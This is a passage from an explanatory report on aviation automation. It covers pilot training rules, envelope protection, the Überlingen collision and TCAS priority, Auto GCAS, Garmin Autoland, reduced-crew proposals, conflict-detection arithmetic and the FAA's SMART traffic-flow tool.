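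The FAA Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation 16-10* (2016) proposed that airlines write rules about managing the flight path, with the automation as one of several tools for doing so. The committee thought many policies wrongly started from how to operate the automation. Rules that cover only that can make pilots feel they can leave the flight path to the automation. The committee also wanted airlines to tell pilots more firmly that they can refuse a controller's instruction, since crews tend to accept complicated ones by reflex. At San Francisco, the crew's difficulties began soon after they accepted an instruction to keep their speed up.

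### Should pilots call out every mode change?

Many airlines have pilots read mode changes aloud from the annunciator. This makes someone look at the display and tells the other pilot what has changed. But it also adds talking at busy moments, when pilots may need to listen to a controller or finish a checklist. According to the FAA, some airlines have found that calling out every change works well until the workload rises, when pilots drop the callouts. Crews are often busiest during the descent and approach, when most automation surprises happen.

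As a compromise, some airlines have the crew discuss expected mode changes in advance and call out only unexpected ones, plus all changes during critical phases such as a go-around. This reduces routine chatter and makes a callout a sign that something may be wrong. But the pilots still have to keep reading the annunciator silently, and the eye-tracking study of 747 crews suggests that they often won't.

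A callout also helps little if neither pilot thinks about what the new mode will do. At San Francisco, saying "hold" aloud would have helped only if someone had realised that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed. The FAA describes a procedure that deals with this better, called "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". The pilots agree on an entry before activating it, then watch the annunciator and the aircraft, and step in if the result is not what they wanted. The FAA bases its advice on airlines' experience, which is weaker evidence than a trial comparing the schemes.

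### What regulators ask for

The Office of Inspector General accepted in 2016 that automation had made flying safer, but criticised the FAA for not checking whether pilots could monitor it or fly without it. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans it reviewed mentioned pilot monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring, apart from listening to callouts. The FAA also could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. One pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

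The auditors asked the FAA for metrics that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots on monitoring, and for standards to determine whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed to define the duties of a monitoring pilot but refused to base training on metrics. On manual flying, it pointed to a training rule from 2013. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new exercises would be enough, and left both recommendations open.

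That rule has applied to US airlines since 2019. Pilots must train in:

- arrivals and departures flown by hand
- flight at speeds just above the stall warning
- loss of reliable airspeed
- recovery from stalls
- prevention of and recovery from upsets, in which the aircraft is in a dangerous attitude or at a dangerous speed
- recovery from a bounced landing

The list covers several of the failures described earlier, including the one that began the Air France 447 accident. But it governs training, so an airline can comply even if its pilots do almost no hand flying on passenger flights beyond takeoff and landing.

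The FAA's *Flightpath Management* guidance of 2022 covers those flights. The FAA still listed it as active in 2026, but it has no legal force. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally, and that the captain decide when, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the quota. The FAA is right not to invent a number, because none of the studies above tested how much practice is enough, but without one an inspector has little to check.

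The FAA also asks airlines to set out when one pilot should take control from the other. One option is a "two-challenge rule", under which the monitoring pilot takes over if the other does not respond properly to two warnings. A clear rule like this might have helped the captain of AirAsia 8501. On long flights with extra pilots, airlines should make sure every pilot gets time at the controls, since some may otherwise make very few takeoffs and landings.

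In Europe, EASA (2013) published an automation policy covering both design and training, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported proposals to revise the requirements for basic manual flying skills and for regular training in managing automation. European airlines must now also train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. ICAO (2019), a working paper to its assembly, proposed that countries identify automation dependency and take steps to reduce it, but did not itself oblige any country to act.

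### More hand flying in busy airspace

The argument for more hand flying is that pilots lose precision without it and may not discover the loss until an emergency. The main objection is that they would be practising on airline flights with passengers aboard, often close to other aircraft.

The 747 study gives some idea of this risk. During the arrival, pilots missed one of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet with the autopilot on. They missed five of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and the same number without it. The differences were not statistically significant, but the errors were worryingly large. With the flight director, the average miss was 968 feet, and controllers may have another aircraft only 1,000 feet away. On a real flight the monitoring pilot should catch most of these errors, but this means hand flying gives both pilots more to do.

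Pilots are also getting fewer opportunities to practise. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automation to follow precise routes, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had greatly increased their use of these procedures for arrivals. Above 29,000 feet, where controllers now allow aircraft to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, airlines require pilots to use the autopilot. Pilots can therefore practise only in a simulator for a situation like that of Air France 447, whose crew lost their autopilot at 35,000 feet.

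Pilots can sensibly practise steering by hand on real flights when traffic is light and the weather is good, sometimes without the flight director, and use the simulator to practise for busy airspace, high altitudes and failures. If an airline's pilots almost never see quiet conditions, they can't make use of permission to fly by hand, so the airline should give them more simulator time.

Pilots can practise many of the thinking skills without turning off the automation. They can estimate where the descent should begin before looking at the computer's answer, or compare height with distance on the way down. Comparing height with distance would have exposed the false path at Hervey Bay, and it adds no risk of straying from an assigned altitude. But pilots have to stay mentally involved while the automation is working well. Casner and colleagues were unsure whether training can make people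 much better at that. Simulator tests with the navigation computer switched off would at least show which pilots had kept up the habit.

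## Who has the final say when the pilot and the automation disagree?

The flight controls may limit what even a well-practised pilot can do after taking over. The captain is legally responsible for the flight, but engineers decide in advance how the aircraft responds to extreme inputs and which systems can act without a pilot's consent. Pilots can override some limits but not others. They must normally follow collision-avoidance instructions from TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, and a few systems can take over flying the aircraft when the pilot seems unable to.

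### Hard and soft limits

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Engineers can therefore build envelope protection into the software.

Airbus uses hard limits that pilots cannot exceed while the aircraft is in normal law. If the pilot of an A320 holds the sidestick fully back, the computers raise the nose only to the highest safe angle of attack. They also limit bank to 67 degrees and, with the flaps retracted, the load on the airframe to 2.5 times gravity.

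Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, have soft limits, which a pilot can override with extra force. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back toward a shallower angle, but the aircraft still banks more steeply if the pilot keeps turning the wheel. Near a stall, the pilot has to pull harder and harder on the column to slow down further.

Supporters of hard limits argue that a frightened pilot can pull all the way back to avoid a mountain without having to judge where to stop. Others prefer soft limits because engineers cannot foresee every emergency, and damaging the aircraft is better than crashing it. China Airlines flight 006 could support either view. The aircraft pulled about 5 g as it came out of its dive, twice what an A320 would allow, but hard limits would also have resisted the roll that began the dive, so the crew might never have needed 5 g.

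The 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo shows the weakness of a limit that pilots can overpower. The turboprop had a device that pushed the control column forward near a stall, but the captain pulled against it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The ditching of an A320 in the Hudson River gives some support to each side. The aircraft's stall protection helped the captain, but the NTSB also found that the software had reduced the effect of his attempts to raise the nose just before the aircraft hit the water.

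### Qantas 72: a protection triggered by false data

Hard limits depend on correct data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply speed, angle of attack and other data began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot soon disconnected. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers responded to false angle of attack readings by pitching the nose down.

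The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick and at first got no response. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The computers checked for false readings by comparing the angle of attack from all three units, and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This check usually worked, but it failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus did not find the flaw in its reviews, simulations and tests when it developed the system in the early 1990s.

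The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That failure rate was within what the certification rules allowed, but Airbus still redesigned the check.

Comparing three sensors does not help if two of them freeze at the same wrong reading, as happened on a Lufthansa A321 climbing away from Bilbao in November 2014. The stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew switched off part of the air data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. Pilots can therefore get past a hard limit, but only if they know to use a switch that seems unrelated to it.

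The Qantas and Lufthansa flights are good arguments for giving pilots an easier way to turn off a faulty protection. They are weaker arguments for soft limits, because the 737 MAX crews could oppose MCAS and switch off its motor, and two of them still lost control. The crashes of Colgan Air, Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, in which pilots stalled aircraft without a working hard limit, killed 440 people, while nobody died on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights. This comparison is crude, and the two Airbus crashes also show that a hard limit can stop working when the crew needs it. On balance, though, the comparison favours hard limits that pilots can switch off.

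Manufacturers also differ in whether pilots can feel what the automation is doing. On some aircraft, pilots can follow it by resting their hands on the thrust levers and control column, while on others they have to read the displays. According to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* (2025), the improvements in EASA's automation policy include training in such differences for pilots who change manufacturer.

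### When TCAS and the controller disagree

TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

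This coordination fails if one crew does the opposite of its order. A controller may unknowingly tell a crew to do so, because controllers generally learn of an order only when a pilot reports it by radio.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on tracks that crossed at right angles. Zurich air traffic control was handling both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes a controller working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years.

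Technicians were working on the equipment that night, and the controller did not know that their work had removed the conflict alert from his screen. The alert would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was off and the backup was faulty, so he was busy trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus at a nearby airport.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
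|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a conflict alert and tries to phone Zurich, but cannot get through |
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 33 | Tupolev copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
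| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. After giving the second instruction, the controller had seen the Tupolev begin to descend and turned back to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem.

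Either safeguard would probably have worked without the other. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also ordered the Boeing to descend. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have had about 31 seconds to separate after a normal five-second reaction time. At the initial rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft would have moved:

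1,500 × 31 ÷ 60 ≈ 775 feet

That would have put them roughly 1,500 feet apart, or somewhat less because the Tupolev had just started to descend.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders, telling the Boeing to climb instead. But the software allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. They were descending almost together, so they never met this condition. A later version made reversals easier in such cases.

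### What changed after Überlingen

The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's ignoring of TCAS as an immediate cause of the collision, but the rules the crew had were confusing. Their operations manual treated controllers' instructions as one of the most important protections against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their judgement and did not cover what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. The crew had never been able to practise this because their simulators did not have TCAS.

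Three months after the accident, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of a controller's instructions. ICAO has since given TCAS priority, as Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes. Pilots may depart from a TCAS order if following it would endanger the aircraft, but they should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that affect its flight path until the conflict is over.

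Giving TCAS priority over the controller makes sense because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other, while the controller has a slightly older radar picture and may not know what either crew is doing. Leaving pilots to choose between them would be harder to justify, since there is no time for a discussion.

On most airliners, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has developed an autopilot that can fly it instead, which EASA first approved for the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to do. This system avoids slow reactions, climbs or descents in the wrong direction, and excessive manoeuvres that bring the aircraft near other traffic. A pilot can still disconnect the autopilot, so the rule about whom to follow still matters.

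### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a fighter pilot loses consciousness or becomes disoriented and could fly a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, when g-forces drain blood from the brain, leaving them unable to follow any order.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot does not react to a warning in time, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor called "recover" over the radio three times, with no effect. The aircraft was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled it out of the dive.

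According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the system's designers ranked preventing a crash third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. This order is sensible because pilots can switch the system off, and would if it kept interrupting low-level flying.

To avoid this, the developers needed to know when an automatic pull-up becomes a nuisance. They had pilots fly toward terrain in different conditions and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up later or earlier than they intended. The developers used these tests to find the earliest moment when pilots would accept an automatic pull-up. The system has to act between that moment and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The developers called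 this interval the "nuisance budget".

Earlier warning systems used height above the ground, but time to impact is a better measure. An aircraft at 1,000 feet has two seconds before it hits the ground if it is descending at 500 feet per second, and 20 seconds if it is descending at 50 feet per second.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, who gave the lack of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system. They also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Interviews with test pilots, who had seen the system work many times, cannot show whether ordinary squadron pilots do this.

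In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. With no failures in that many trials, the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below about 0.2%. Published counts of the crashes it has prevented vary with their date and the aircraft they include:

- Shapiro reported four F-16 pilots saved by 2016.
- AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force's research laboratory, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.
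- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots.
- EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

Some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves, but the blackouts leave little doubt that the system has saved lives. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths:

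0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74

The F-35 has had the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) since 2019. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA version for light civil aircraft, measuring how well it prevents crashes and how often it would annoy pilots.

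### Emergency automatic landing

An airliner's autopilot can land the aircraft only after a crew has chosen the runway and set up the approach. Garmin's Autoland, for smaller aircraft, does all of this itself in an emergency, such as when the pilot collapses. According to NBAA (2021), the US business aviation association, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses a suitable airport, avoids terrain and lands.

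Autoland's first real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the pilots were conscious and chose to let it continue because the flying conditions were complex. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and neither pilot was hurt.

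Garmin confirmed that this was the first time Autoland had been used from start to finish in an emergency, according to Saudi Gazette's *Airplane lands itself after in-flight emergency, in a first for aviation automation* (2025). Jalopnik's *Autoland Emergency System Sees First Practical Use As Plane Loses Pressurization* (2025) quotes a statement from the local fire department confirming that firefighters responded to an aircraft emergency at the airport that afternoon, but the evidence that Autoland flew the landing comes from Garmin and the aircraft's operator.

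Autoland's automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, although the operator said that neither pilot was incapacitated. The false report did no harm, and acting on a false alarm is better than doing nothing when a pilot has passed out, but it gave controllers wrong information about who could fly the aircraft. The landing was also an easier test of authority than the emergencies Autoland was built for, because two healthy pilots were watching and could have taken over.

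### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. Extended minimum-crew operations would have one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations, a later step, would have one pilot for the whole flight.

The manufacturers argue that automation already handles most tasks in cruise. They think one pilot could safely manage while the other sleeps, given better systems to reduce the workload and detect an incapacitated pilot, and perhaps help from the ground. Long-haul flights, which often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest, might then need fewer. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

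A research group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR studied the idea for EASA, using interviews, a survey and simulator experiments. Its conclusions appear in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They found several problems with leaving one pilot alone for 150 minutes, the period in their experiments:

- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The experiments had a 15-minute recovery period in which the woken pilot was not allowed to help, but most pilots found it hard to stay out of an emergency.
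- If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask.
- In one simulation, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.
- A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated and can ask questions to make sure. Sensors are not yet as accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
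- Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, which is less than 150 minutes.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that this way of flying is as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. They did not show that it is more dangerous. Manufacturers did not give them details of some planned systems, so they could not judge how well these would work. One of the simulator experiments found no effect of sleepiness on crews' performance, but few pilots took part.

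Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit either, unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours. This weakens the commercial case, although manufacturers could reasonably reply that new limits would be part of the plan.

In June 2025, EASA accepted the conclusion on safety for current cockpit designs. It will first develop "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if experience shows that the technology improves safety. It had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that Airbus is expected to continue its research.

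Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they called the study "a clear validation" of their concerns and accused supporters of putting commercial convenience ahead of safety. Both sides have a financial interest, the unions in protecting jobs and the manufacturers in selling aircraft. But the unions' main safety argument, that a second pilot catches mistakes and notices when a colleague is unwell, matches the study's findings.

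A second pilot can also act as a check on a pilot who means harm, but only if the second pilot can get into the cockpit. In March 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An airliner with one pilot would need automation that could detect when the pilot was unfit to fly and had the authority to act. On the King Air, two healthy pilots could have switched Autoland off when it reported that they were incapacitated. A system meant to stop a pilot could not let that pilot switch it off, so a false alarm could leave a healthy pilot unable to take back control.

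## How does computer-generated traffic information reach a controller's decision?

Before the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller could see both aircraft on his screen, but maintenance work had removed the software warning that their paths were about to meet. Without such a warning, a controller has to spot conflicts by comparing the positions, heights and speeds of every pair of aircraft in the sector. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, although a controller can quickly dismiss most of them because the aircraft are at different levels or moving apart.

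Software can continuously estimate where each aircraft is, predict where it will go and check whether any two will come too close. If so, the controller sees a warning or, with some tools, a suggested solution, and usually gives the pilot an instruction by radio. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an error in position or speed can carry through to the instruction.

### From radar track to predicted path

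A radar on the ground sends out a signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with its identity and altitude. The direction and timing of the reply give the aircraft's position. A long-range radar may take about 12 seconds to turn once, and in that time an aircraft at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles. Many aircraft also broadcast their position from satellite navigation about once a second, using a system called ADS-B.

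In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council expert panel expected ADS-B to eventually replace radar, which is slower and less accurate, but worried that someone could jam or fake the satellite signals. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in how the FAA manages such threats, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

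Software joins successive positions into a track, which gives the aircraft's speed and direction. The simplest prediction extends the track in a straight line, which is usually good enough for a minute or two. To predict further ahead, the software also needs the planned route, the level the controller has cleared the aircraft to, the wind, and how fast the aircraft can climb. Climbs are hard to predict because two aircraft of the same type can climb at quite different rates, depending on their weight and the speed their crews choose.

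Errors in predicted position grow with time. If the predicted speed is wrong by 10 knots, the predicted position is wrong by about 0.3 nautical miles after two minutes and 3.3 after 20, which is two-thirds of the usual 5-mile separation minimum. The software will also go on predicting the old path if a controller clears an aircraft to a new level by radio and does not enter the change in the computer.

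### Two aircraft at a crossing

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. The first is 40 nautical miles from the crossing and the second is 44. Each covers 8 miles a minute, so after *t* minutes they have 40 − 8*t* and 44 − 8*t* miles left to fly to the crossing. Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between them:

distance² = (40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²

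This is smallest after 5.25 minutes, when the first aircraft is 2 miles past the crossing and the second is 2 miles short of it:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 nautical miles

The two aircraft would come within 5 miles of each other at the same level, though they would not collide. Controllers call this predicted loss of separation a conflict. At a right-angled crossing with equal speeds, the closest distance is the first aircraft's lead divided by √2, so a 4-mile lead would bring the two within about 2.8 miles of each other. The first aircraft would need a lead of about 7.1 miles for them to pass 5 miles apart.

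Now suppose the second aircraft flies 36 knots slower, at 444 knots, or 7.4 miles a minute:

distance² = (40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 7.4*t*)²

The closest point now comes after about 5.4 minutes, with the first aircraft 3.49 miles past the crossing and the second 3.77 miles short of it:

√(3.49² + 3.77²) ≈ 5.1 nautical miles

The conflict is now resolved, but by a small margin. If the wind gave the second aircraft a speed of 447 knots instead of 444, the two aircraft would pass 4.9 miles apart. A careful controller would want a larger margin, or would put one aircraft 1,000 feet lower, because vertical separation does not depend on the wind forecast.

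### Conflict alerts and conflict probes

A conflict probe is a planning tool that looks for conflicts many minutes ahead. A conflict alert is a warning that separation may be lost within a minute or two. The original crossing, with both aircraft at 480 knots, shows why a controller might want both:

| Time from now | First aircraft | Second aircraft | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 miles before crossing | 44 miles before | 59.5 miles |
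| 2 min 53 s | 16.9 miles before | 20.9 miles before | 26.9 miles |
| 4 min 53 s | 0.9 miles before | 4.9 miles before | 5.0 miles |
| 5 min 15 s | 2.0 miles past | 2.0 miles before | 2.8 miles |
| 5 min 37 s | 4.9 miles past | 0.9 miles past | 5.0 miles |

A probe could show this conflict at the start, when slowing one aircraft by 36 knots would remove it. An alert set to two minutes would appear 2 minutes 53 seconds later. If the controller then slowed the second aircraft by 36 knots, the two would pass only 3.9 miles apart. To pass 5 miles apart, the second aircraft would have to slow by about 73 knots at once, which an airliner in cruise can't do.

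The controller would have to turn one aircraft or change its level. At 1,500 feet per minute, a descent of 1,000 feet takes 40 seconds. That leaves 80 of the 120 seconds for the controller to notice the alert and choose and give an instruction, and for the pilot to repeat it back and start the descent.

Looking further ahead gives the controller more options but makes the prediction less certain. A probe therefore needs a rule for handling two aircraft that will probably miss each other but might not. An alert involves less uncertainty, but one that simply extends a climbing aircraft's track may warn of a conflict with traffic above even if the aircraft is about to level off. Such false alerts affect how much controllers rely on either tool.

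Probes can also change how controllers share their work. A busy US sector may have a radar controller, who talks to pilots and handles immediate problems, and a second controller, who plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The National Research Council panel supported probes but warned that the planning controller might use one to approve the direct routes pilots ask for, making the traffic more complicated. The radar controller, who did not choose those routes, might then understand the traffic less well. If the probe suddenly failed, that controller would have to separate the more complicated traffic without it.

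The panel wanted simulations of how complex traffic would become and a way for the whole team to follow route changes. Bainbridge had raised a similar worry about plant operators.

### From a warning to a clearance

The controller has to turn a warning about two aircraft into an instruction that a pilot can follow. Before sending one of them 1,000 feet lower, the controller has to check that no other aircraft is there. The new level may also have to be acceptable to the next sector's controller. The pilot repeats the instruction back so that the controller can catch a misheard number.

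Controllers can also send some instructions as text, through a system called data link. The panel recommended using it mainly for routine messages and using voice for urgent or unusual ones. It also recommended that a pilot choose to load each instruction into the aircraft's flight management system, because a crew could lose track of what the messages contained if they loaded automatically.

Controllers also need to know what TCAS has told pilots to do. In 1998, four years before the Überlingen collision, the panel recommended making TCAS orders available for display on controllers' screens. The Zurich controller had no such display and missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

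### Where machine learning enters

Conventional software predicts an aircraft's path from equations, using assumptions about its weight, speed and engine power. Machine learning can instead use recordings of past flights to estimate how aircraft usually climb, slow down or turn on a particular route. This helps when the true weight or the airline's habits are unknown, but the estimates are less dependable in conditions that are rare in the recordings, such as an unusual storm.

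Predicting paths is especially useful near an airport, where controllers merge several streams of arrivals into one line with a suitable gap between each pair. Turning an aircraft too early leaves it too close to the one ahead, while turning it too late wastes runway capacity. CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* describes a European research project, ORCI, that has trained models to help with these turns at Lisbon and Barcelona.

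The project chose these two airports because their arrival routes differ. At Lisbon, aircraft fly along an arc until the controller turns them toward a common point. At Barcelona, they fly a long leg away from the runway and then turn back, and the controller adjusts the length of that leg.

ORCI's models predicted the distance between aircraft with an average error of about 0.4 nautical miles, or about 10 seconds of flying at 150 knots, a typical speed on final approach. Controllers told the researchers this was a good starting point. But a low average can include a few large errors, which are the most likely to cause trouble. The project had not yet tested in a simulator whether the tool reduces controllers' workload.

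Advice of this kind is older than the current interest in machine learning. By 1998 the US was about to install the Center TRACON Automation System, which helped controllers manage arrivals. (A TRACON is a facility that controls traffic around airports.) The National Research Council panel liked that the system only gave advice, and thought it could work out things that controllers would find difficult. The panel also warned that relying heavily on the system could make traffic denser and more complex.

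Software can also suggest how to solve a conflict. For the crossing, it might try slowing either aircraft, turning it or changing its level, then discard the options that create a new conflict and rank the rest. It can do this with fixed rules or with a model trained by trial and reward, as in some of the research Carvell and colleagues reviewed. The controller still chooses an option and gives the instruction, and letting the software issue it would be a much larger step.

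### Automating information more fully than decisions

The National Research Council panel argued that software should do more to inform controllers than to decide for them. It divided a controller's task into three parts: gathering and combining information, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. It recommended a high level of automation for information, as long as the software was reliable. Software could also make most of the decision in tasks with little risk or uncertainty, but in riskier tasks it should at most suggest a preferred option.

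The panel added that when software offers a single suggestion, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice. A controller who has to say "descend to flight level 340" is more likely to think about whether the instruction makes sense than one who lets the computer proceed.

The main reason for this caution was that automation sometimes fails. According to the panel, the safety of a failure depends on how much more time the controller has to respond than he or she needs. Automation can reduce this margin by letting more aircraft use the same airspace, which may leave less time before two of them come too close. It also gives controllers less practice at solving conflicts themselves, so they may need longer to respond. The panel warned planners that a system could look safer if they used the median response time instead of the slowest, because half of responses take longer than the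 median.

Information and decisions are hard to separate in practice, because a probe that lists three conflicts has already influenced which aircraft the controller considers. If it leaves out a fourth, the controller may never think about that conflict. The panel counted this kind of filtering as automation of information, but a mistake in it can be as harmful as a bad suggestion.

The other difficulty is that the riskiest situations may leave the least time for a person to decide. TCAS, for example, gives crews an order rather than a suggestion. The panel did not rule out automation that does more than suggest, but wanted any such design to protect people's vigilance, skills and ability to recover from a failure. Its recommendation seems most convincing when a controller has several minutes to decide. The recommendation also relied on expert judgement, because the panel lacked good data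 on how people respond to rare emergencies and asked for more studies.

### SMART: planning traffic before it reaches the controller

The FAA's newest AI tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), works at an earlier stage, in traffic flow management. It looks for times and places where there will be more flights than the airspace or an airport can handle, then recommends different routes or departure times. For example, if 30 flights are due at an airport in an hour when thunderstorms will limit it to 22 landings, eight need to arrive at another time or go elsewhere.

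The FAA's short guide *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says the tool can find "potential conflicts before they occur". These conflicts are clashes between schedules, routes and capacity, whereas a conflict probe looks for two particular aircraft that will lose separation. SMART might prevent the crossing described above by rerouting one flight before takeoff, but it would not warn the controller that the two aircraft were going to pass 2.8 miles apart.

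SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts demand and capacity and updates its recommendations as conditions change. General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026) reports that the FAA wants to use it to plan hours, days and even weeks ahead. It uses predictive AI and machine learning rather than generative AI, the kind that writes text, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

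In June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build SMART. The company already supplied a similar tool, Flyways AI, to flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* Its 12-year contract is worth about $875 million. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) shows that the award covers both SMART and the larger system it belongs to, Flow Management Data and Services, though news reports often give the full amount as the price of SMART alone. The larger system will replace the software the FAA now uses to balance traffic against capacity.

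Limited use of SMART began on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three main airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). On 10 November the FAA announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres, which handle mostly high-altitude traffic between airports.

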